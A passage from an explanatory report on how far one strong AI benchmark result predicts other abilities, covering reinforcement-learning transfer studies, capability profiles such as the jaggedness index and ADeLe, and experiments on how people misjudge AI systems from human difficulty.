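One failure from the tool test shows how a new habit can hide an intact skill. The task was to request five facts about axolotls from a software tool. The original model made one correct request. After RL, the model made the same request but then invented further exchanges and repeated its requests, so the scoring program marked the answer wrong.

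The account fits the mixed results, but Cheng and colleagues developed it after seeing many of them. To forecast transfer, an evaluator would need to know which strategies the new task requires, how often the model used them before training and how similar the tasks look to the model. Outsiders rarely know any of this about a commercial system, so the account is more useful as a reason to expect both gains and losses than as a way to calculate them.

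### Success over many attempts

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering the number of problems it can solve at all. Imagine a test with two problems. Before training, a model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 0.3% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from about 25% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, its average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from about 98% to 50%, because the original model had about a 95% chance of solving the second problem.

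Cheng and colleagues measured both rates for Qwen before and after RL on mathematics:

| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| BoxNet (a reasoning puzzle) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

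The changes on the AIME are too small to mean much. Each year's contest has 30 problems, and the drop for 2024 comes from two of them, one that the original model solved three times in 1,024 attempts and one that it solved once. The gain on BoxNet is larger. The original model already succeeded there on rare occasions, so the training had some successes to amplify.

If a developer set a record by choosing the best of thousands of attempts, an evaluator can't assume that the system's training widened the range of problems it can solve, even within mathematics. Training may make a system more likely to succeed on a single attempt whether it widens or narrows that range.

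### Which domains transfer

Two studies from 2026 trained small models on one domain at a time and reached opposite conclusions about mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) compared mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing SQL database queries. It reports lower bounds, which are accuracies that the model very probably reaches or exceeds. Mathematics was the best domain to train on. It improved all three others, and the lower bound for general knowledge was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy.

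SQL was the most isolated domain. Models trained on other domains had lower bounds under 13% on SQL accuracy. After training on SQL, the lower bound on mathematics accuracy was 4.0 points below the original accuracy. The real loss was probably under 2 points, because with 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each, the formula at 95% confidence puts the bound about 2.4 points below the measured accuracy.

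The answer format may explain part of this pattern. The mathematics and general-knowledge tests both required the final answer in the same kind of box, while the SQL task used a different marker and let the model query a database over up to five turns. A model that learned to box its answers during mathematics training would score higher on general knowledge even if its reasoning had not improved.

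The size of the change also suggests that training brought out existing abilities. Zhu and colleagues compressed what the model had learned from mathematics into 7,726 bits, less than one kilobyte. That is far too little to hold much medicine or law, which the general-knowledge test covered. Most of the gain must have come from better use of what the model already knew, or from better presentation.

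Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained models separately on six domains, using 1,000 questions from each. Training on mathematics was among the least effective ways to improve performance in other domains. Training on questions about tables added 14.6 points to scores for predicting what a computer program would do, while training on mathematics added only 5.0.

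Yang and colleagues also compared the directions in which each domain's training pushed the model's parameters. When two directions are similar, a small step that helps one domain should also help the other. The direction for tables was similar to those for several other domains, but the directions for mathematics and programming had little in common with the rest and often pointed partly the opposite way. They suggest that pretraining had already included so much mathematics and code that further training only sharpened specialized skills.

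They used these measurements to choose what to train on next. Compared with sampling all six domains equally, their method spent less time on mathematics and raised the average score across domains from 31.8% to 33.9% on one model and from 29.2% to 31.3% on another, without lowering mathematics scores.

The two studies used different models, amounts of training and sets of other domains, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Together, they show that training on mathematics doesn't always transfer well to other domains. If Yang and colleagues are right about pretraining, this transfer should shrink as models get better at mathematics, so it should be especially small for a model with a superhuman result.

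### Gains that almost any training produces

Scores on task B may also rise after training on task A for reasons that have little to do with A. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on math problems, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, and a reward model (a model trained on human preferences) scored its responses.

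The chat training improved mathematics almost as much as the mathematics training did. The score on MATH500 rose from 71.6% to 79.2% with chat and 79.8% with mathematics. On the programming test HumanEval, both copies went from 58.5% to more than 82%. Mathematics training had a clearer advantage on the AIME, where the score rose from 7.7% to 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for chat training. It also did better on a second programming test, MBPP, where the score rose from 44.1% to 61.1%, compared with 56.4% for chat training.

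The results were different for conversation, where the chat copy did best. In a comparison of written responses judged by another AI model, the original model won 4.3% of the time, the mathematics copy 29.9% and the chat copy 61.2%. With a different judge, the gap was smaller but the order was the same. The researchers found similar patterns with a larger model, which had 8 billion parameters.

Better formatting can't explain the mathematics gains here. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that only 1.8% of the original model's responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% with either kind of training.

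If two such different kinds of training raise programming by similar amounts, most of the gain probably comes from something they share, such as practice at completing a task. A before-and-after comparison would credit mathematics with all of it. A better experiment includes a second copy with the same amount of training on something unrelated, and measures transfer as

(score on B after training on A) − (score on B after training on something unrelated)

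By this measure, training on mathematics raised HumanEval scores by less than one point instead of 24, and MBPP scores by about 5 points instead of 17. The smaller numbers are likely to be the better guide for commercial systems, which usually get plenty of general training before a developer adds specialized training and so probably already have most of the gains that the two kinds of training share.

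### What to ask a developer

These results can be added to the basic rule for updating. Suppose a system scores x on A, and that d of those standard deviations came from training aimed at A. Suppose also that each standard deviation of that gain changed B by t. Then

expected B = r × (x − d) + t × d

The correlation r applies to the score the model had before targeted training, and t applies to the gain from that training. Suppose a system scores +4 on A, with 3 of the 4 coming from targeted training, and r = 0.68. The basic rule predicts +2.72 on B. The new formula predicts +0.68 if nothing transfers (t = 0), +1.58 if t is 0.3, and +0.38 if t is −0.1. Dividing these predictions by 4 gives 0.17, about 0.40 and about 0.10, which replace the correlation of 0.68.

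To estimate d, the evaluator should ask for the score on A from just before the targeted training began. If the score was already +4, d is zero and the full correlation applies. The earlier score is better evidence than a developer's claim that it did no special training for A.

The training method affects t. If the developer used worked examples, the evaluator should start near zero, or lower if B needs a different style of answer from A. If the developer used RL, a small positive value is reasonable for tasks that need similar step-by-step work. In the three runs where researchers used RL to train a 12- or 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, LiveCodeBench scores rose by 10.9, 5.9 and 0.3 points. Zero is a better starting point for instruction following, because the same runs changed IFEval scores by +0.8, −6.6 and −1.2 points. In both cases, the forecast should include some chance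 of a loss.

The evaluator should also ask what else the model was trained on and in what order. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics training, Qwen scored 30.2% on a set of contest programming problems instead of 23.6%. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training after chat training lowered the model's win rate in conversation from 61.2% to 52.2%. If the developer also trained the model on B directly, the evaluator should not count the gain from that training a second time as transfer.

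Any before-and-after scores on other tests are better evidence than a guess at t, if the developer shares all of them, not just the gains. The evaluator should also check that the earlier model got a fair test, because badly formatted answers can lower its score and make a modest gain look like 55 points.

All the controlled experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues point out that even some open models are far larger, such as one version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion. Larger models might share more between skills, or they might have less to gain from transfer, and we can't tell which from these studies. Usually only the developer of a frontier system can test it for transfer, by taking the version from before the special training and repeating that stage twice, once with the data for A and once with unrelated data.

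## Describing a system by a profile instead of a level

A profile gives each ability its own entry, including abilities that nobody has tested, so readers are less likely to mistake one very high score for a description of the whole system. That score fills one entry, and every other entry holds an estimate with a margin of uncertainty, which is wide where the evaluator has little evidence.

Researchers have proposed several kinds of profile. Some mainly show how a system differs from people, while others can also be used to predict how it will do on a new task.

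### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, build a profile from a model's z-scores against a human baseline, and cut off anything beyond a limit C:

clipped z = max(−C, min(C, z))

With C = 3, a z-score of 2 stays at 2, a z-score of 10 becomes 3, and a z-score of −5 becomes −3. The clipped scores for all the tasks form the jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is the jaggedness index:

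J = √(average of (clipped z − mean clipped z)²)

An index of 0 means that the system is equally far above or below people on every task, so a system that is much worse than people at everything can still have an index of 0. The index can't exceed C.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model with z-scores of 1.99 on the AIME and −1.02 on visual puzzles. The mean of the two scores is about 0.49, and each lies about 1.5 from it, so the index is 1.50. The index for Gemini 3 Pro is lower, at 0.91, because it improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics. Two benchmarks are far too few to describe either model, and the researchers don't endorse these two in particular.

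The index depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator includes. If the profile included three mathematics contests with the same result instead of one, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would fall from 1.50 to 1.30 without any change in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest choosing tasks from a list of cognitive abilities, practical skills or things people use AI for. Cognitive theories have ten to twenty broad categories, while one European list of professional skills has about 14,000 entries.

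The index also depends on which people are used as the baseline. If the AIME baseline were the Canary Institute's estimate for all young Americans instead of the contest's entrants, the index would be about 2.5 without clipping and 2.0 with C = 3.

### What clipping hides

Clipping keeps one enormous score from dominating the index. If no human can do a task, for example, the human standard deviation is zero and the z-score of a system that can do it is infinite. But clipping also hides how far the system exceeds humans, which is what makes a narrow superhuman result interesting.

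If a system matches the average person on nine tasks and scores +10 on a tenth, its index with scores clipped at C = 3 is 0.90, the same as if the tenth score were +3. Without clipping, the index would be 3.0.

Clipping can reverse a trend. Suppose a developer's first model scores 0 on nine tasks and +3 on the tenth, and its second model scores +1 on the nine and +10 on the tenth. The gap between the best task and the rest has grown from 3 to 9 standard deviations, but the index falls from 0.90 to 0.60, so the second model looks smoother than the first.

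Morris and colleagues admit the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1). This would make the limit easier to interpret, but it would hide just as much. They also mention the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that ignores outliers. If it replaced the standard deviation in the index, the system with nine ordinary scores and one of +10 would get an index of 0.

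An evaluator should therefore report the unclipped score separately, with the number of attempts and the scaffold used to get it. The evaluator should use the index only to describe how uneven the system's abilities are within the range of human performance.

### People as the yardstick

A critic might object that a system is jagged only in comparison with people. If we took a typical language model as the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro might look smooth and people would look jagged.

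Morris and colleagues agree that the concept is "inherently anthropocentric". They still use a human baseline because many of the safety and usability problems they want to prevent come from differences between people and models. One such problem is the misplaced trust that results when users judge a model as they would a person. They also warn that a profile built from human cognitive categories could miss abilities that people don't have.

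This is a good reason to show users a jaggedness profile, but it doesn't mean the index can predict performance on an untested task. Predicting that requires knowing which abilities correlate in AI systems. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) profiled six systems and found larger differences between abilities than between model families. Some of the unevenness may therefore be common to current AI systems, and an evaluator who knows the pattern can predict that part.

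### Four abilities instead of one

The ordinary ECI gives each model a single capability score. In late summer 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended it to four scores and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers. One number can't describe both people and models well, because most people do very well on abstract puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

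The extension is a multidimensional item response model. Each test-taker has four abilities. Each benchmark has a loading on every ability, a difficulty, and a guessing floor, which is the score that random answers would get:

total = sum over the four abilities of (loading × ability)

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × S(total − difficulty)

S is the same S-shaped curve as in the ordinary ECI. Suppose a four-option test has a floor of 25%, a difficulty of 1, and loadings of 1 on science and 0.5 on puzzles. A system with abilities of 3 in science and 0 in puzzles has a weighted total of 3. Subtracting the difficulty leaves 2, and S(2) is 0.88, so the system's expected score is 91%. A system with an ability of 2 in both has the same total and the same expected score.

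In this model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. That is a big assumption for a system with one superhuman ability, because enough strength in science would produce a high expected score no matter how weak the system was at puzzles. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two versions made worse predictions.

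The Lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
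| Legacy question answering | Older tests that most models had nearly mastered by 2024 | Unknown, because nobody ran the purest of these tests on them |

For each human group, the probability that models have passed it in science is between 85% and 95%. But every model since 2023 is above the human groups in science, which suggests that this ability mostly reflects how much a test-taker can recall across a whole field. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model got 81% and people with a doctorate in the field averaged 43%, but few people would conclude from this that the model is a better chemist.

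These results come from a table that contains only 6% of the possible scores, or about six per test-taker. Without added assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation found two different sets of abilities. The Lab therefore assumed that better-qualified groups of people are at least as good as less-qualified ones at everything, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the one before. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities.

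Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. On average, those runs placed people 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.71 units higher on fluid intelligence. If these placements are right, the best models will soon pass every human group on long tasks but are still worse than the average person at abstract puzzles. The science result is the most secure, because the human groups moved by only 0.04 units there.

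The assumption about new releases makes a single extreme score especially hard to interpret. If a new model has a superhuman science score and no puzzle score, the assumption still raises its puzzle estimate. An evaluator who wants to know whether the science score is evidence of better puzzle-solving should check how much of the puzzle estimate comes from this assumption.

The Lab tested the model on scores it had left out. Using four abilities predicted those scores much better than using one, by about 1,000 units of log predictive density (the sum of the logarithms of the probability densities a model gives to the actual results), with a standard error of 33. Some of that advantage probably comes from the human groups, which one number describes badly. The model can forecast a system's score on a benchmark only if other test-takers have already taken it, because their scores are needed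 to estimate the loadings.

### Rating what a task demands

An evaluator can judge which abilities a task requires by reading it, even if nobody has attempted it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its method, ADeLe, rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. GPT-4o rated the questions using written guidelines, and its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

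A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, for example, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that demand level 3 in logic and no more than level 3 in anything else. They can then compare a model's abilities with a new question's demands. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

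For each of 15 models, they also trained a program to forecast success on individual questions from the 18 ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured these forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, added a comparison with a single rating of overall difficulty:

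| Questions to forecast | ADeLe ratings | A language model trained on the question text | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. The forecast probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with average errors of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points for the three kinds of question. Detailed ratings therefore help, but on a new benchmark they are only modestly better than asking how hard each question is.

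The forecasts lost more accuracy on new benchmarks for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think one cause is that too few of the questions were hard enough to challenge the best models. If so, the performance of a system with a superhuman result would be even harder to forecast with the same questions.

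Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank successes above failures, not the share of forecasts that are correct. For example, always predicting success for o1 would be correct 84% of the time, because o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, but would give an AUROC of only 0.5.

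ADeLe also has no good way to record a superhuman result yet. According to Zhou and colleagues, a question's level reflects how many people would have to try it for there to be a more than 95% chance that at least one gets it right. Level 3 corresponds to 1,000 people and level 5 to 100,000. A question that no one alive could answer would be at about level 10, but the ratings stop at "5 or more" and few questions are rated that high. Ability scores above 5 come from extending a fitted curve beyond most of the data.

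ADeLe has a clear advantage for judging an unusual system, because its profile needs results from only that system and not from a population of similar ones. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis looks for differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all the models in a table share or that all of them lack.

Rating the demands of task A also shows which abilities in the profile its score is evidence about. If A requires a lot of logic and no understanding of other minds, success on A is direct evidence about logic only. A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it requires. In the team's analysis, nine of 14 benchmarks got 0% for how well the abilities they measured matched those they claimed to measure. The ratings can also mislead when a specialized system, such as a calculator, does a task without the abilities people need for it.

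### When a task needs several abilities

The same profile can give very different forecasts depending on how the evaluator combines its entries. Suppose a task needs two abilities, and a system is 10 units above the demand on one and 2 units below it on the other. If strengths can offset weaknesses, the average margin is +4, and the S-shaped curve gives a 98% chance of success. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the margin is −2 and the chance is 12%.

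Prunty and colleagues use a formula that can move gradually between these two rules. Anyone evaluating a narrow superhuman result has to consider which rule is closer to the truth, because under averaging, one extreme ability would guarantee success at almost any task. Zhou and colleagues found that a compromise (AUROC 0.757) worked slightly better than a simple average (0.741) or a geometric mean (0.738), which gives more weight to weak abilities. These small differences are weak evidence for the compromise, and they come from models without such extreme profiles.

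Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work, then combined the answers with the AI profiles. The resulting scores compare how well a system suits different tasks, but they are not probabilities of success. An employer could use them to choose which tasks to try first.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a profile of ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give an AI system and a large sample of adults the same private tests, then record the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

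The framework's example profiles are hypothetical, and it doesn't report how accurately profiles predict performance. It supports only the broad forecast that a system below the human median on any faculty will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. It also recommends testing systems directly on the work they will do. Percentiles, like clipping, hide how far a system surpasses people, because a system that beats everyone in a sample of 1,000 people gets 100% whether it is slightly better than the best of them or far better than any living person.

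### Updating the whole profile from one score

The two-skill rule extends to a whole profile if the evaluator keeps track of how each ability varies with the others. Covariance measures this, and equals the correlation between two quantities multiplied by their standard deviations. In the normal model, a new score changes the estimate of every ability k at the same time:

change in k = (covariance of k with the score / variance of the score) × (score − expected score)

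Suppose mathematics, coding and puzzle ability all have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among AI systems. Mathematics has a correlation of 0.6 with coding and 0.2 with puzzles. A system scores +4 on a mathematics test whose noise has a variance of 0.25, so the variance of the score is 1.25:

| Ability | Estimate before | Estimate after | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0 | 3.20 | 0.45 |
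| Coding | 0 | 1.92 | 0.84 |
| Puzzles | 0 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The same score moves the three estimates by very different amounts. The system probably has above-average puzzle ability, but the evaluator is almost as uncertain about that ability as before.

Explaining away can also happen within a profile, when a test score depends on more than one ability. Suppose mathematics and coding abilities are unrelated, and a test score is their sum plus noise with a variance of 0.5. After a score of +4, the estimate for each ability is 1.6. If another test then shows that mathematics ability is exactly 3, the estimate for coding falls to 0.67.

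Two abilities can covary in a profile because AI systems that are good at one tend to be good at the other, or because a test can't separate them. Prunty and colleagues profile each system on its own and start with no covariance between abilities, so any covariances in their profiles come from the tests and can't show which abilities tend to go together across systems.

The correction for targeted training applies to every entry in the profile. If 3 of the 4 points in the mathematics example came from such training and none of that gain transfers, the estimates fall from 1.92 to 0.48 for coding and from 0.64 to 0.16 for puzzles.

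## How people generalise from one AI success, and how the public reacted to AlphaGo

Most people who hear about an AI success judge the system's other abilities by what they know about which skills go together in people. They don't look up correlations or ask how the developer trained the system. Several research groups have measured how people make these judgments, usually by paying participants to predict what a chatbot will get right.

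### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. It starts from a sound way of judging people. Suppose half the pupils in a school are strong and solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while the other half are weak and solve 80% and 20%. A pupil who solves a hard problem has a 75% chance of being strong, because strong pupils are three times as likely to solve it. Solving an easy problem raises the chance only from 50% to 54%. A failure matters more on an easy problem, where it lowers the chance to 20%, than on a hard one, where it lowers the chance to 33%.

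The trouble begins when people use the same ratings of difficulty for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux write this as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). If a system finds the "hard" problems no harder than the "easy" ones, solving a hard one is no better evidence of its ability. Someone with a λ near 1 will still treat it as much better evidence. A superhuman result is the extreme case, since not even the best person can match it.

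To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems, from fourth-grade to high-school level, from an international school test called TIMSS. They defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92. They gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which ran on the model GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It got 82% right, but human difficulty didn't predict which ones, since it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level.

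Next, 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen person had solved particular problems, and 911 others predicted whether ChatGPT had. Each participant attempted ten problems, gave a percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had solved each one, and could earn a small payment for accuracy.

| | Random person | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 67% | 82% |
| Average prediction | 64% | 80% |
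| Prediction for the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Prediction for the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Slope of prediction on human difficulty | −0.65 | −0.32 |

The participants predicted ChatGPT's average performance almost correctly but misjudged which problems it would fail. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, they lowered their prediction by 3.2 points, when they should not have lowered it at all. They therefore overestimated its performance on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

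Projection may be stronger than the two slopes suggest. The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep as the slope for people, possibly because people think computers are better at mathematics. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about human test-takers, the slope for people was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

Another part of the experiment measured how much a single result changes a forecast, which is closer to the evaluator's question. About 800 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and predicted again. A success on a problem that about 87% of people fail raised the forecast by roughly 13 points more than a success on one that 7% fail. Failures on easy problems lowered the forecast by about 5 points more than failures on hard ones.

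Similarity may be a simpler explanation for some of the 13 points. The problem to predict was always hard, so success on another hard problem was more relevant than success on an easy one, and that alone could justify a larger update. But similarity can't explain the result for failures, because failing the easy problem changed beliefs more even though it was less similar to the problem being predicted.

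GPT-3.5 is now many generations old, and its similar performance across difficulty levels is a result for that model on that test. The experiment's findings about people don't depend on it. Projection doesn't always mislead, because human difficulty may well predict the failures of some other system. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it a bias. Someone who knows nothing about how a system works needs some initial basis for judging it, and a user who ignored human difficulty and learned task by task might take much longer to form a useful opinion.

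### Giving the machine everything or nothing

If a single ability determined success at everything, a system that beat people at one task would beat them at the rest. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, a firm that projects fully ends up using AI for all of its tasks or for none, even when using it for only some would be most profitable.

In one experiment, participants went through 60 problems, picking either a person or an AI for each one and seeing whether their pick succeeded. They then decided who would handle a final batch of ten easy and ten hard problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. That would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people.

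One group was shown an AI called "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. The other was shown a "black box", which the instructions described without any reference to a human. In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

These percentages come from groups of 59 and 58, so 34% and 15% are about 20 and 9 people. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced over-adoption, but people did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in that sample misjudged which set was harder for humans, so they told the second sample that one set was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. Both samples therefore support the drop in over-adoption, but only the smaller one supports the claim that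 people chose better.

Some over-adoption would happen without any projection. A participant who split the 30 easy problems evenly between people and the AI would see the AI do at least as well as people about 30% of the time by luck. The participants' final beliefs are better evidence of projection. In the Morgan group, those who rated the AI highly on easy problems also tended to rate it highly on hard ones, while in the black-box group the two ratings had become uncorrelated. The plainer black-box presentation seems to have weakened the correlation people assumed between the AI's performance on easy and hard problems.

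Projection can also turn people away from a good system. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, picks its answers from advice that humans have checked, but it sometimes matches a question to the wrong answer. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. For about half the parents, the useless answers were misunderstandings that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The rest saw stranger mistakes, such as advice on brands of baby food.

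Other parents had rated the strange and ordinary mistakes as equally useless, but the strange ones lowered participants' expectations of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who saw the strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. But for a program that matches texts by its own measure of similarity, a strange mistake is little better as evidence of overall quality than an ordinary one.

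### Which skills people expect to go together

The TIMSS experiments used only mathematical problems. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how far people generalize across subjects, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature, physics and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that takes people from the answer they saw to their prediction about the other question.

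When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs did not change people's minds. So they trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would, and mostly used those from then on. Their final collection of 18,972 judgments is therefore good for studying what kinds of evidence people respond to, but it overstates how often people respond.

BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably lower people's confidence about a question on metabolism, and that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their confidence about arithmetic. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones, so one failure affects beliefs about more questions than one success does.

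Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this pattern arises because people regard ability in mathematics as more closely related to ability in physics than to ability in literature. If so, the public does roughly what the evaluator does, using correlations between abilities, but bases those correlations on experience of other people. This would explain why people don't infer skill at cookery from success at Go, but do assume, sometimes wrongly, that a system that can do hard mathematics can do easy mathematics. Vafa and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed a basic arithmetic question that people expected it to get right.

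Mistakes like this can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose users work out the first model's limits and give it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. They assume the second can do any mathematics and give it 100 questions of each kind. It gets 200 out of 300 right, or 67%, even though it can do everything the first model can.

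Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models when mistakes are costly, but the evidence for this is weaker. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight models, then scored how well those beliefs matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for a user who relies on a model when its chance of being right is above 50%, but worst (0.379) for a user who requires 99%.

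The best score at the 99% threshold, however, was only 0.392, for the much weaker Alpaca 7B. At a 90% threshold, GPT-4 still came first. With a threshold of 99%, the score is close to the average probability people would give to a model being wrong on the questions it gets wrong. All eight scores therefore imply that people would give the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. People were overconfident about every model, and only slightly more so about the largest.

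### Carrying an impression from one task to the next

People also form a general impression of an assistant and carry it into new tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. The assistant was scripted to be 30% accurate on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. A participant who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the assistant began the next with about 3 points more.

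Biswas and colleagues treat any such carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard is too strict for real assistants. Skills correlate positively across language models, so a user who knows nothing else should generalise somewhat from one task to another. Whether 3 points in 10 is too much depends on how strongly the particular skills correlate.

Within each task, people moved their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same data and found that the stated belief did not change at all in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. In the trials where it did change, the slope was 95% of the Bayesian amount, compared with about half across all trials. The 95% figure exaggerates how well people update because it excludes beliefs that didn't move, and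 someone who reports 70% twice may have changed their mind slightly in between. Still, a survey that reports only the average would miss the difference between people's two responses, no visible change and a nearly full update.

People project themselves onto an AI system when predicting its choices as well as its abilities. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people expect an AI system to choose as they would, about as strongly as they expect this of other people, but that their predictions are considerably less accurate for the AI.

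People also seem not to know when AI help is worth having. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI assistance to speed up 18 of 24 tasks. It made the difficult tasks about 26 seconds faster and the easy ones no faster. Participants made the familiar mistake of extending a real advantage on hard tasks to easy ones, though this experiment measured time and not accuracy.

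There is less evidence about how to correct such beliefs. The black-box result suggests that describing AI in less human terms may help, but changing the words alone may not be enough. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like wording. The wording made no substantial difference to opinions on matters such as whether AI will replace doctors. The study had 815 participants, including a separate group that read warnings about AI.

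This doesn't contradict the experiment with Morgan, because Hou and colleagues asked for opinions about AI in general, while Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to choose between a person and a particular system whose successes and failures they had watched. Morgan also had a name, a logo and a typing effect, so the difference in wording was only part of the treatment.

Using a system may also help. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found that short videos influenced what mental capacities people thought language models had, and that the effect was generally weaker among those who then used a model's answers to look up facts. Even after 60 problems with immediate feedback, though, a third of the Morgan group still gave the AI everything.

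### Fear, attention and forecasts in March 2016

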